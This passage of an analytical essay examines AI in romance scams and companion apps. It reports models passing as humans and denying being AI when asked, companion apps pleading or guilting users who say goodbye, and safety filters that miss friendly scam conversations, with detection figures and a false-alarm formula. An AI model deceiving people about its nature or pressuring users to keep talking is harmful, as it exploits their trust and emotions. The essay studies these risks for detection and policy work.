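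The AI was also more available. Participants typically sent it 70 to 80 percent of all their messages, and it could restart a conversation that had gone quiet. They may have written more because they trusted it more, or come to trust it because it was always available. In the debating experiments, the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when researchers limited its length and speed, and the same might happen here. Availability would help a scammer either way, but it is a different advantage from emotional skill.

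Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, which the researchers put down to lack of time or interest. This doesn't obviously favour either partner, but those who stayed were probably the ones who enjoyed texting strangers. They had also agreed to talk every day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. Most had university degrees, so Gressel and colleagues think typical victims would be easier to fool. That is plausible, but a university had introduced the participants to their partners, so they also had less reason for suspicion than somebody who gets an unexpected text.

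Finally, nobody asked the participants for money. Installing a free app for a new acquaintance is a small favour, and the people who did it might well have refused to invest $500. The experiment shows that a model with suitable software can pass as a friendly person for a week and win more trust than a briefly trained human, but it does not estimate how many people such a system could defraud.

### Keeping scammers talking

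CHATTERBOX uses the same abilities against scammers. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues built it to pose as potential victims so they could study long scams as they unfold (*Victim as a Service*, 2025). Earlier programs wasted scammers' time by much simpler means; *Send to which account?* (2025) describes Re:Scam, which answered fraudulent emails from fixed templates, and Lenny, which stalled telephone scammers with recorded clips. A scripted program can therefore hold someone's attention for a while if that person badly wants the conversation to continue, but it would struggle with a scammer who chats about the weather, baseball and family for a month before mentioning money.

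The researchers invented 37 people with jobs, relatives, hobbies and synthetic selfies, and gave them accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky. The accounts never contacted anyone first. When a scammer made contact, a language model (DeepSeek-V3 at first, later Kimi K2) played the victim, and the conversation could move to WhatsApp.

In trials, a model not given the time would say "good morning" in the evening or ignore a gap of several days. The software therefore attached the time and platform to every message and gave the model the character's full biography. As in the romance-baiting experiment, much of what made the model believable over many days came from the software around it.

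Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact and CHATTERBOX talked to 568 of them. Conversations with at least ten turns averaged 44 messages and 7.8 days. The longest had 487 messages over 46 days. The scammers wrote about two-thirds of the messages. In most conversations the scammer asked questions to check that the victim was real, and in a fifth of them the scammer asked for a selfie.

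These figures leave out the shortest conversations, including any in which the scammer quickly spotted the deception. Staff also approved the first ten exchanges with each scammer, checked in at least every ten scammer messages after that, and could choose or rewrite replies. They had to approve every selfie and every move to WhatsApp. So CHATTERBOX doesn't show that a model could keep up a false identity for 46 days without human help.

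A scammer who keeps writing isn't necessarily convinced. Someone with a quota may continue with a doubtful prospect because it takes little effort, and many scammers were probably copying from scripts. One scammer accidentally sent what was apparently a request for a language model to improve a sentence's wording, so models may have written text for both sides of some of these conversations.

CHATTERBOX is better evidence of how patient scammers are. When a cryptocurrency address appeared, it typically came after about 74 messages, and only 2.9 percent of conversations got that far. A test lasting five minutes, or even a day, would miss the part of the scam that causes the harm.

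### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps generally advertise their characters as AI, so they have less to hide than a scammer, but they can still manipulate users. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* uses the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships to get them to act in the product's interest rather than their own. The term includes designs that don't cause a false belief. Some examples are older than generative AI, such as a pop-up whose "no" button implies that the user has let somebody down.

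*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. A GPT model played the user of six apps and said goodbye after four replies from the companion. The researchers collected 200 responses to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. These included implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user with questions, and writing as if the companion were physically holding the user back.

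Five of the six apps produced such replies, according to the summary of the work in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that in experiments with members of the public, the tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is the largest increase, not the average. People who have just said goodbye normally write almost nothing more, so even the largest increase could amount to a handful of messages.

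The pleas appeared after only four replies, and in at least one app, Replika, the researchers opened a new profile for every conversation, so the companion had no shared history to draw on. This kind of pressure therefore doesn't require long-run memory, though memory might make it stronger. A rule-based bot could also print "Please don't go", but a language model can fit the plea to what the user has just been talking about.

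The companies may not have deliberately written these replies into their products. A model that has learned from novels and film dialogue will have been trained on many scenes of lovers begging each other to stay, and training that rewards longer conversations could reinforce the pattern. The effect on the user is the same either way, and a company that knows about these replies and profits from them can't reasonably call them accidental. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) counted 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022, and found substantial manipulative design and gamelike features in the five it examined.

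AI companions may not be habit-forming for everyone who tries them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. However, researchers assigned the companions, and people who seek one out may respond differently.

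*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on AI companions, recommends that apps let conversations end naturally and never suggest that the AI has needs the user must meet. It also recommends letting users delete memories or leave without emotional pressure, because remembered details and a shared history can deepen the bond.

### Why filters miss friendly conversation

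Companies that build on language models often run a filter over the messages to catch abuse and crime. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these filters on conversations invented by GPT-4.1, with 250 of each type. The romance-baiting conversations covered a week of chat before any attempt to take money, and experts checked a sample of them. The table shows the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

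| Type of conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 (%) | OpenAI's moderation tool (%) | Google's Perspective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Overpayment scam | 75.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a zero detection rate for romance-baiting, because every flag was a false alarm. For example, OpenAI's tool flagged gentle teasing about awkwardness as harassment.

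Long conversations give a filter many chances to make such a mistake. If it wrongly objects to a share q of harmless messages, the chance that it flags a conversation of n messages is

P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A week of romance-baiting came to roughly 280 messages. At that length, a false alarm on only one message in about 1,300 is enough to wrongly flag 18.8 percent of conversations.

The OpenAI and Google tools look mainly for abusive or toxic language and also missed the tax scams, so their failure to catch romance-baiting is little evidence that it is especially hard to detect. Llama Guard is a more useful comparison because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency, but almost none of the friendly romance-baiting conversations.

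Real scammers are friendly too. Spokoyny and colleagues had a language model classify the tactics in CHATTERBOX's conversations, and it found attempts to be liked in 96 percent of them and urgency in only 7 percent. A message reminding someone to eat lunch is the same whether a friend or a scammer sends it. Whether it is deceptive depends on who sent it and why, which the text doesn't show, so a stricter filter would mostly block more messages from friends.

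Gressel and colleagues propose checking the whole conversation instead for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. This should work better when one system has access to all of it. But a scammer may use a model only to translate, then move the victim to another app and have a senior colleague make the pitch. The company that runs the model would then see a long, affectionate chat that stops before anyone mentions money.

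Another approach is to warn the user. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that highlights manipulative wording in a chatbot's reply, names the tactic and possible motive, and keeps a running count over the conversation. The count could help users notice pressure that seems harmless in any single message. The interface would suit companion apps better than scams, because a scammer would not install it for the victim.

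### Disclosure rules

Gressel and colleagues tested whether someone who suspects that a new friend is a program can find out by asking. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the persona from the experiment and asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it came from an AI.

Newer models did somewhat better when the researchers repeated the test in 2026. Greenberg reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted to being AI when the questioner objected that the deception was unethical. When asked plainly, GPT-5.5 admitted it less than half the time and Claude never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro denied it throughout. Anthropic's rules forbid customers to use Claude for scams or to impersonate a human. The company responded that Claude Opus 5 had behaved appropriately in 97 percent of the romance scams that Anthropic simulated. The researchers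 suspect that those simulations include the request for money, which is much easier to recognise than the weeks of friendly chat before it.

Laws increasingly require disclosure that a chatbot is AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Another, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person could be misled, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. Older consumer law can also apply. The FTC treated Ashley Madison's claim that its fake profiles were real women as ordinary deception, without using a special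 rule about bots.

These laws can restrain a dating site or an app company that regulators can find and fine. They will not deter a criminal syndicate, so preventing scams depends more on whether the companies that supply the models can detect the misuse. A notice that a companion is artificial corrects a false belief but does not remove the pressure to keep talking, because a user who knows she is talking to software may still feel guilty about logging off.
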